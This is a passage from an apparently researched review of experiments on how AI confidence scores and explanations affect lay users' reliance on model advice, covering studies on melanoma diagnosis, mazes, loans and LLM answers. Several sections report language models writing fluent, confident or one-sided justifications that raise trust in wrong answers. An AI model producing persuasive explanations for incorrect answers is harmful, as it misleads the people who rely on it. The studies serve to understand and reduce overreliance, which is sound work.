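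In a further test, He and colleagues labeled the same scores as visual fidelity, contrastiveness or simply the AI's confidence. The label hardly affected people's accuracy or overreliance. Apparently they took any high percentage as a reason to believe the answer. That is convenient if all the numbers on a page support the same conclusion. But if people pay so little attention to labels, a careful caption may not stop them from reading a predicted risk as confidence, or a model's overall accuracy as the probability that a particular prediction is right.

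Better-calibrated scores also tended to be more useful. When the researchers showed different kinds of score with the same caption, calibration error accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in people's accuracy. This estimate is rough because they compared only four kinds of score: two individual scores, their average and their product. The average was better calibrated than the product across the larger set of everyday-knowledge questions, but the product differed more between right and wrong answers. Calibration and the size of this difference probably both matter, but four scores are too few to separate their effects.

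### One number or several

A single score helps if it directs people's limited attention to the cases most likely to be wrong and they can do something about those cases. Adding more numbers can undermine this. In the image study by He and colleagues, people who saw two scores side by side did better than those who saw only the explanation, but the largest improvement came from a single combined score. The study compared each display with the explanation alone, not with the other displays, so the evidence that one number works better than two is only suggestive. The advantage is plausible, though, because people who see 50 percent and 57 percent have to work out how to combine them, whereas the software can do this for them and show 29 percent.

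People can also judge a number differently when another number appears beside it. Peters describes an experiment in which people rated a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning nine dollars at 9.4 out of 20 on average. Another group rated the bet 14.9 when it included a possible loss of five cents, even though the loss made it slightly worse. Nine dollars apparently looked more attractive next to five cents. In a later study, only highly numerate people reacted this way, so being good with numbers doesn't always protect people from misleading comparisons.

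A model's accuracy may similarly affect how people see its confidence. A confidence of 70 percent could look weak next to an accuracy of 83 percent and strong next to one of 60, although its meaning is the same. Cau and Spano summarise a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the effect of confidence on whether people followed a model depended on how far they believed its stated accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. If so, people may give more weight to accuracy, which can't help them tell one case from another.

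A designer with room for one number should therefore probably show the confidence score, after checking that it is calibrated on the kind of cases users will see, and explain the model's accuracy once in the instructions. A lay user who sees a low score still has to decide what to do next. He et al. replaced the visual fidelity score with a description of which details the second model had and had not confirmed. People were more accurate and believed fewer wrong answers with the description than with the score. Replacing the contrastiveness score with a list of other answers that the explanation also supported made people less accurate. An unconfirmed shadow, for example, gives the user a specific reason to doubt that a photo shows noon, whereas a list of other possible answers mostly gives them more to consider.

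## How explanations raise trust in wrong answers

People often feel surer of a judgment after reading more about a case, even when it hasn't made them more accurate. Psychologists knew this long before anyone showed lay users explanations of model predictions.

Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965) is about psychologists who gather material on someone until they feel able to predict what he will do. Oskamp gave psychologists and students a young man's case history in instalments and asked the same questions after each one. They grew more confident with every instalment, but their answers hardly improved.

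Experts on horse racing showed much the same pattern. Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, described a study, then still under way, that used horse races to examine the stress of information overload. According to an account reproduced in *Thinking about the information basis of analysis* (2012), eight experienced handicappers picked the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they would most want from a list of 88 about a horse's record. They then predicted the results of 40 past races four times, with more of their chosen facts each time. On average, they were no more accurate with 40 facts than with five, but they were more confident.

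The handicappers had chosen these facts themselves, so they considered them useful. The extra facts did not make their predictions much worse. The danger was that people who feel well informed have less reason to doubt an answer.

Neither study involved advice from a model. A horse's record is a set of facts about the case, whereas an explanation usually gives reasons for one answer. If plain facts can raise confidence without raising accuracy, such reasons could well do so more strongly. But greater confidence doesn't always change behaviour. In the first apartment-price experiment, people who saw two weights said they were slightly more confident in the model but did not follow it more closely.

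### Overload or persuasion

Suppose a model prices a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at 1.5 million dollars, with a page of reasons beside the price. A buyer may accept the price because of overload: she read about the bathrooms and never noticed that there was only one bedroom. She may also accept it because of persuasion, if she noticed the single bedroom but decided the price made sense after reading that buyers pay well for extra bathrooms.

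The two causes predict different results:

| Test | If the cause is overload | If the cause is persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| ask her afterwards how many bedrooms there were | she doesn't know | she knows |
| replace the reasons with neutral text of the same length | she still accepts the price | she is more likely to reject it |
| print the number of bedrooms in large type, without comment | she is more likely to reject the price | she still accepts it |

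A researcher would need more than one of these tests, because a buyer might remember the single bedroom when asked but never have thought about it while judging the price. The comparison with neutral text matters most, because a study that compares an explanation only with a blank space changes both the argument and the amount to read.

In *Explanations that backfire*, Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022) asked 573 participants to judge AI systems that decided which patients to treat first or predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. Participants saw no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. As the researchers had predicted, opaque explanations lowered trust and understanding. Simple explanations unexpectedly had stronger effects on both than detailed ones. Information overload may explain this difference, but that is a guess.

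In their paper's subtitle, Ferguson and colleagues attribute the lower trust to information overload, but their experiment measured judgments about the systems, not decisions made with their help, and participants had no wrong prediction to catch. The detail may have overwhelmed participants, or they may have found something in it to object to, in which case their lower trust could have been sensible. Ferguson and colleagues also discuss whether the results depend on how subjective the task is. A simple explanation that raises trust would be a problem if people then trusted wrong answers too.

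### Reasons from a language model

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these reasons affect people who don't know the answer.

Researchers asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had used ChatGPT to write one paragraph supporting the right answer to each question and another supporting the wrong one. Some of Theta's answers came with the matching paragraph, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers let participants follow the links but asked them not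 to do their own searches, and didn't tell them during the task whether their answers were right.

These are the percentages of participants who gave the correct answer:

| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

With an explanation, people accepted right answers 11 points more often and wrong answers about 5 points more often. Because the gain was larger than the loss, their average accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5 to 47.7 percent. By a rough calculation, chance could explain the 5-point change. But the change also had little room to be larger, since 78 percent of people had accepted the wrong answers without any explanation. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's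 mistakes often matched what people already believed.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justifications for right answers 5.52 on average and those for wrong answers 5.51, so they evidently could not tell good reasons from bad ones. When Theta was wrong, an explanation raised participants' confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.47. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65 percent to 28 percent, even though such a question might have exposed the mistake.

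Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The Brazil example contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent of the time when it was consistent. Nineteen participants wrote that they had rejected answers because of contradictions.

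Most participants accepted an answer even when the same paragraph contained evidence against it. Persuasion is a poor explanation for this, because anyone who compared the two numbers would see that the argument was wrong. Many participants probably skimmed the text or didn't do the division. This resembles overload because they missed information in front of them, but one short paragraph is much less to take in than a crowded screen. The contradictions also arose by accident and in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

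Sources on their own made people accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, partly because some people read them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but opened none. However, 61 percent of participants never opened a link, and those who did spent about twice as long on a question. They may also have been more careful already, so opening the links may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

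Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit when the answer was wrong. In those cases, people were right 31.8 percent of the time with sources alone, 23.1 percent with sources and an explanation, and 21.8 percent with only the answer. Adding a confident explanation may therefore make links less useful for checking an answer.

### Neutral and persuasive writing

If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive wording should make people follow the model more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 participants. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether a student would pass a course.

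Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. One group saw only these. The others also saw an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage people from skipping them. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

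Only the neutral explanation clearly made people rely on the model more than they did when shown a prediction alone. The researchers had expected reliance to rise as the writing became more persuasive. The somewhat persuasive explanation came close to a clear effect, but the extremely persuasive one had a weaker effect. Its exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off, and people took much longer to decide after reading it.

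None of the explanations reliably changed accuracy. The model was right about 70 percent of the time, but whether following it more often raises accuracy depends on which predictions people start to follow. Suppose a model is right on 14 of 20 cases. If people follow its right predictions 3 percentage points more often, they gain an average of 14 × 0.03 = 0.42 correct answers. If they also follow its wrong predictions 7 points more often, they lose 6 × 0.07 = 0.42, and their accuracy stays the same.

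In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that when people saw explanations, their reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

The result suggests that an ordinary list of reasons can persuade people, even without sales language. But the experiment can't rule out overload, because participants who got an explanation also had more to read alongside the table of facts. The three styles were similar in length and reading difficulty, so comparing them tests the effect of wording but not of extra text. A group that read a neutral paragraph with no argument would have helped separate the effect of the explanation from that of the extra text.

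People may also like an explanation without acting on it. In a 2025 study described by Marusich and colleagues, Martens and colleagues turned feature attributions and counterfactuals into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the originals in at least 90 percent of cases, and they often understood the model better. Yet stories based on feature attributions did not change how often people's decisions agreed with the model's. In a 2025 experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people overestimated language models' accuracy when they saw the models' usual explanations. Someone who overestimates a model's accuracy has less reason to look for errors, even if she reads every word.

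### Arguments for and against an answer

Most explanations give only reasons why an answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people judge an answer better when they also see reasons why it may be wrong.

The participants were 125 high-school graduates. Each received eight very hard problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. The model answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

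One group saw only the answers. A second saw arguments for each answer, and a third saw arguments for and against each answer. A fourth saw the model's full reasoning trace, the long text that some models generate before answering, and a fifth saw a summary of the trace.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
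| arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

People who saw one-sided arguments accepted more right answers and more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. People who saw arguments for both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and still accepted more right answers than those who saw no explanation.

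In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted right answers about 15 percentage points more often than people who saw no explanation, and accepted wrong answers equally often. They also made as many correct judgments as people who saw explanations of both sides. The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but these figures support a milder conclusion.

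The researchers' main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was lowest, at 40.9 percent, for people who saw both sides, and highest, at 47.3 percent, for people who saw no explanation. The researchers nevertheless claim in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust. In a footnote, they attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge.

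The study is also small. Each group of 25 people made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of up to about 14 points between two groups could easily be chance. The 7-point drop for people who saw both sides is well within that range, and the researchers report no significance tests with these figures. When participants said they did not know how to solve a problem at all, which is the situation most like a lay user's, they judged 58.9 percent of answers correctly with the full trace and 56.7 percent with the two-sided arguments.

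The results are tentative evidence against information overload. People judged slightly better with a full trace than with its summary, even though the trace is much longer. Adding the case against an answer also seems to have helped, although it gave people more to read. The arguments in the text probably mattered more than its length.

Participants' ratings of the traces fit persuasion better. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. A helpful rating was therefore a poor sign that the trace had improved their judgment. But participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful simply because they already agreed with the answer.

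Participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83 percent of the time, more often than any other kind, even though a separate model had written them afterwards. They rated the actual traces helpful least often. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw responses in isolation trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

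### What people read into an explanation

A person can also draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate explanation. Suppose a seller reads in a counterfactual explanation that the estimate for their apartment would drop by 30,000 dollars if it had one bathroom fewer. A change in floor area might lower the estimate much more, but the seller could easily conclude that bathrooms are the most important feature, since they are the only feature in the explanation.

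Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how often people make this kind of mistake. Their 200 participants saw four kinds of explanation:

- the structure of the model
- a picture of which combinations of features lead to which prediction
- a counterfactual
- the importance of each feature

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and another that it left open. A careful reader would accept the supported statement and recognise that the explanation did not settle the other.

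People found it easier to recognise what an explanation contained than what it left out. They were good at recognising statements that feature importance and the picture of predictions supported, but they also drew more unwarranted conclusions from these two than from counterfactuals and model structures, which were harder to understand.

Confidence was a useful guide to whether people had understood only for the statements the explanation supported, where those who were right were also more confident. On points the explanation left open, people who misread it were more confident than people who recognised its limits. If designers ask users whether they understood an explanation, the most confident answers may therefore come from those who read too much into it.

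Xuan and colleagues used two simple models and explanations that described them accurately, so deception or a faulty explanation can't account for the mistakes. Overload doesn't explain them well either, because the misreading was worst where the explanation was easiest to follow. However, participants only judged statements about a model and didn't make decisions with it, so the study doesn't show how much these misreadings would harm decisions. People in the apartment experiments may have made the same kind of mistake if they took the model's weight on bathrooms as a fact about the housing market.

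People can also underestimate how well they understand a model. In a study of university admissions by Cheng and colleagues, summarised by Xuan and colleagues, people who could see inside the model understood it better but did not feel that they did. Overload is again suggested as a possible reason, but it was not tested directly.

### Physicians and lay people

People who know a subject can compare an explanation with what they already know. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines how this knowledge changes the explanation's effect. *Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026.

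In the lay experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged each photograph with and without advice from an AI, which was right on ten of the twelve. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some people also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, or similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

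On average, the advice raised accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. Most of the gain came from harmless moles, and the figures imply that people became only about one percentage point better at recognising melanomas. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| Shown to lay participants | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
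| with heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| with similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| with written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. The additional harm compared with showing only the prediction was barely statistically significant. Across all twelve photographs, accuracy did not differ reliably among the four displays.

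Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation gained 4.8 points on right advice and lost 6.5 on wrong advice. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then:

net gain = 4.8 × *p* − 6.5 × (1 − *p*)

When the AI is right 83 percent of the time, as in the study, the written explanation produces a net gain of about 2.9 points. The gain falls to zero when the AI is right about 58 percent of the time, and below that the explanation does more harm than good. This calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a less accurate AI. It also treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, although patients would not.

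The written explanations seem to have worked mainly by persuasion. Xu and colleagues found that they rarely contained invented signs of disease. More often, they applied real warning signs to features that were unclear in the photograph. In one case, the AI called a harmless but unusual mole a melanoma. The explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves, a recognised warning sign. A lay person who looked back at the photograph would have seen the uneven shape and, because of the explanation, mistaken it for confirmation of the diagnosis.

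Xu and colleagues also had dermatologists rate the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations helped lay people more than heat maps or similar photographs did, and the advantage was especially clear when the dermatologists rated the explanation as poor. Lay people were therefore probably influenced more by the fluent prose than by the quality of the reasons. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, and a more hesitant explanation might have done less harm.

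In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the disease in a photograph, with hundreds of possible diagnoses. Without the AI, their first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time. With it, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with a prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

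When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protected the physicians, and it may have. But the physicians' accuracy started at only 11.5 percent, so it could not have fallen far, whereas lay people started near 70 percent. A physician who would have given a wrong diagnosis anyway loses no accuracy by switching to the AI's wrong one.

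The researchers also tested 320 medical students on the same task to compare levels of expertise. More of the students than of the physicians counted as "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. This is better evidence, but a student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and gave a different wrong one would also count as deferential. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how little the students knew, not how readily they deferred. The lay experiment avoids this problem because it had only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it.

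Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with a written explanation than without the AI, even when the AI was wrong. For lay people, written explanations made the match worse when the AI was wrong. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

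The benefit of explanations may be clearer for specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately when the AI gave explanations than when it gave only predictions, with accuracy rising from 84.0 to 86.3 percent in one part of the study. The gain did not depend on their experience, so further experience may matter little once a person knows enough to check the reasons.

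## When explanations improve decisions

A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a solution by following its line from entrance to exit and seeing whether it crosses a wall. If a model only names the exit, a person has to solve the maze to find out whether the model is right.

Mazes are therefore a good counterexample to the idea that lay users should always see less. The line clutters the picture, but it can help people catch mistakes they would otherwise have accepted. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used mazes to test a theory of when explanations help people do this.

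### The cost of checking

Someone who receives a model's answer can accept it without effort, check it, or work on the problem alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow the idea from behavioural economics that people, like the simulated user in CoXAM, weigh the effort of each option against its likely gain, often without noticing. If so, overreliance depends on circumstances that a designer can change.

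Suppose a model is right on four mazes out of five and each correct answer earns one cent. Checking its answers can add at most one correct maze in five, worth an average of 0.2 cents per maze. Few people would search a large maze for that. If a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents per maze. An explanation can make checking worthwhile at either rate of pay if it reduces the effort enough.

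The researchers think this is why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. In one, people estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photo, and the explanation listed the model's estimate for each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much work as judging the meal, so people had little reason to use it.

### Five maze studies

Participants from Prolific chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people scored alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the suggestion was wrong, the line crossed a wall. Participants practised with feedback, then did the main task without feedback.

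In the first study, with 340 people, the line clearly reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. If the published estimate is in log odds, as it appears to be, the line cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer to about a sixth. People who saw the line also chose the right exit more often overall. The line made no clear difference in the easy and medium mazes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations help when a task is hard enough. This is plausible, but their result for easy mazes is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on hard mazes, and none of their hypothesis tests directly compared the line's effect on the two. For the easy condition, they kept only mazes that everyone had solved in a pre-test, so participants probably made few errors that an explanation could have prevented.

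The second study is more convincing. Some people saw the route as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a line. The directions describe the same route but are slow to follow through a maze. On medium and hard mazes, people accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the line. They did about as well with the directions as with no explanation.

Next, the researchers tried to make mistakes obvious by turning the line blue where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer on the hard mazes. However, software that can detect the crossing could reject the answer without a person's help. The result shows how far overreliance can fall, but designers could rarely highlight mistakes this way in a problem that still needs a person.

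The last two studies tested this weighing directly. In one, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent. In the other, people chose between 100 credits for working with the suggestion alone and a smaller payment for working with an explanation too. They gave up about 17 more credits for the line explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions.

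Someone selling her own apartment has far more to gain from checking a price than participants in the first apartment-price experiment, who earned a flat fee. But a stronger motive helps only if she has a way to check the price, and few tasks are as easy to check as a maze. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI, in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), that "maybe we need to build" techniques that make checking much less work than doing the task, since developers have few of them.

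### Answers that people can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. The paper counts decisions as improved only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

A verifiable explanation can make even a poor model useful. In their example, an AI names the right one of 1,000 possible labels for an image only 10 percent of the time, while a person working alone is right 80 percent of the time. If the explanation always reveals whether the AI is right, the person can accept the correct labels and work out the rest herself:

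0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

She is now right 82 percent of the time, although the AI is wrong on nine images out of ten.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from published experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people working with the AI did better than either alone. Three of the other 24 also showed it, but in those three it also occurred when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results had been reported, which makes it easier to find such a clear pattern.

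The same kind of explanation can let readers verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer without reading further. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

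Apartment prices are more like the film review, because a model's weights don't show what anyone would pay. Fok and Weld list the apartment-price experiments among those whose explanations don't let people verify the predictions. They also point out that when chance affects the outcome, as it does with loans, no explanation can fully verify a prediction. Two applicants with identical features may get the same prediction, yet one may repay and the other default.

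People sometimes need more information to verify an AI's answer. If the question is which of a maze's three exits is closest, seeing the AI's route to one exit isn't enough, because another route might be shorter. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help where showing only one would not. They haven't tested this, but it is a good argument against judging an explanation by its length.

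### Reading without being able to check

If people weigh effort against gain, they should read an explanation mainly when they expect to learn something from it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* supports this with data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and chose again. When the AI agreed with their first answer, they spent about half as long on the second choice.

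In one explanation, the researchers also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those tested missed it. They had little reason to read on, because the instruction came with the easiest case and everyone who saw it had already given the same answer as the AI.

However, reading for longer did not reliably help people spot bad advice. The explanations used coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text to show how much each feature contributed to the AI's answer. People spent the most time on the text explanations and were also most likely to switch to the AI's answer after seeing them. Overall, when the AI disagreed with them, people switched 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong.

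The cost-benefit account therefore seems better at explaining when people read explanations than whether reading them protects people from overreliance. Making an explanation easier to read reduces overreliance only if reading it lets people check the prediction. In a maze, someone who makes the effort finds the wall that blocks a wrong path. Someone who reads that a student's grades counted towards dropping out learns the model's reason, but can't tell from it whether this student will drop out.

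### The average effect of explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of 33 studies. In these studies, people chose between set answers, so the results don't cover estimates such as apartment prices. Haag compared people who saw predictions with explanations to people who had no support and to people who saw only predictions.

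Because the studies used different tasks, Haag expressed each result in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary:

effect size = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

The table below shows what Haag's averages would mean if people made 20 loan decisions and their scores had a standard deviation of 3 correct answers. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person with explanations scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

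| Explained predictions compared with | Effect size | Extra correct answers out of 20 | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no support | 0.52 | 1.56 | 64% |
| predictions alone | 0.09 | 0.27 | 53% |
| predictions alone, low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.15 | 51% |

Most of the benefit evidently comes from the prediction. Adding an explanation would give roughly one more correct answer for every four people in this example. This may be an overestimate, because the effect was largest, at 0.28, in the studies at high risk of bias, such as those where it was unclear how people were assigned to groups. In the studies at low risk, the effect was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance.

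These results will disappoint anyone who expects explanations to improve decisions, but they are also evidence against a general "less is more" rule. If explanations usually overloaded people, the average effect should be negative. In the studies at low risk of bias, the plausible range runs from a loss of 0.04 standard deviations to a gain of 0.14, so serious harm to average accuracy is unlikely.

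The type of explanation did not account for the differences between studies. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these gaps could be due to chance. The last two estimates are imprecise, so a modest advantage for one type remains possible. Haag suggests that what matters is how well an explanation fits the task, and Fok and Weld make a similar point about highlighted text. But the meta-analysis did not measure fit or test whether verifiable explanations did better.

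Haag also says the effect of explanations depends heavily on the setting. But removing five unusual results out of 68 eliminated most of the variation beyond chance and hardly changed the average. This suggests that explanations made little difference in most of the settings researchers have tried, although leaving out the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

### Why a larger review found a benefit

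Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) reached a more favourable result for explanations in *AutoAnalysis*. They built a self-updating meta-analysis in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code).

People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found a similar gain (0.64) and shortfall (0.23). The results for ordinary apartments in the apartment-price experiments also fit this pattern.

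In an exploratory analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. This is compatible with Haag's small effect because the comparisons are different. Haag compared people who saw explanations with people in the same study who saw only predictions. AutoAnalysis compares how much people gained over working alone in experiments with explanations and in other experiments without them, and those experiments may differ in many other ways.

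For example, suppose people working alone are right 60 percent of the time. In one experiment, a weak AI without explanations raises this to 65 percent, and in another, a strong AI with explanations raises it to 75 percent. The gain is three times as large in the experiment with explanations, even if the stronger AI accounts for the entire difference. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate such causes, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

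The kinds of AI and task also differ. AutoAnalysis excludes simple predictive models and includes creative work, with speed and quality among its measures. A programmer who asks for code and gets an explanation with it may be able to use the explanation to finish the job, whereas a loan officer who sees which features lowered an applicant's score has less to work with. Haag's result is therefore the better guide to the effect of adding an explanation to a prediction, and AutoAnalysis gives a reason to test explanations from newer systems directly.

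### The most an explanation could add

An average effect near zero can mean that explanations failed to improve decisions or that there was no room for improvement. To distinguish between these, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) calculates how well an ideal decision maker could do with the available information.

Suppose 100 people apply for loans, and the only useful feature is whether they have missed a payment before:

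| | Repaid | Did not repay |
|---|---|---|
| no missed payment | 54 | 6 |
| missed payment | 16 | 24 |

Someone who knows only that most applicants repay should predict repayment for everyone, and will be right 70 times. Someone who uses the feature perfectly will predict repayment for the first row and default for the second, and will be right 54 + 24 = 78 times. The information is therefore worth at most eight correct decisions:

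greatest possible gain = best score with the features − best score without them

If people who see only the model's prediction already get 75 right, an explanation can raise that to at most 78. A rise from 75 to 76 would look tiny in a meta-analysis, although it would be a third of the possible improvement.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the features and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision maker who already has both. Real people can still benefit, because they overlook features or misjudge their importance. Before designing an explanation, researchers can calculate how much these mistakes worsen people's decisions.

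The researchers applied their method to two earlier studies. In the first, people were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they had a lot to gain from explanations. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and their own judgments already used nearly all the information in the explanations. Their accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points, as the researchers would have expected from their calculation.

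Guo and colleagues also dispute that an explanation has to be verifiable. An unverifiable explanation could still help by drawing attention to something useful in the case, or by warning people that the model is unreliable so that they use their own knowledge. This seems right in principle and fits the results of the red warning in the apartment-price experiments.

The hotel review results are weaker support because highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Random highlighting can't help people verify a prediction or point them to the right evidence. Fok and Weld include the original study among those in which the AI was much better than the people, so explanations may have helped simply by making people follow the AI more.

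People would have done much better on ordinary apartments by copying the model, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain why seeing its weights did not help them.

### Learning from outcomes

People may need to see how a model's predictions turn out before they can use its explanations well. For example, a loan officer could learn from past outcomes that the model is often wrong when it relies heavily on an applicant's age, and then watch for that reason in later cases. Without those outcomes, she couldn't tell which of the model's reasons are unreliable.

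Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this effect in the 74 studies from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten of those studies gave participants feedback, meaning the right answer, during the main task. The researchers compared the performance of people working with AI to that of people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. People who got explanations but no feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than this benchmark. Those who got both did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference when people had no explanations.

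The contrast is large, but the studies with both feedback and explanations came from only four papers, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback randomly. In one of the four papers, Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Fok and Weld note that people working with the AI in that study did better than either alone, even without explanations. The choice of tasks may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit. When Berger and colleagues checked other differences between the studies one at a time, the direction of the result stayed the same.

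In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations did not improve decisions even with feedback. But 20 cases may be too few to learn when a model goes wrong, especially if its mistakes have little in common. Many lay users see the outcomes of far fewer cases. A person selling an apartment may see one outcome in ten years, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

### What averages hide

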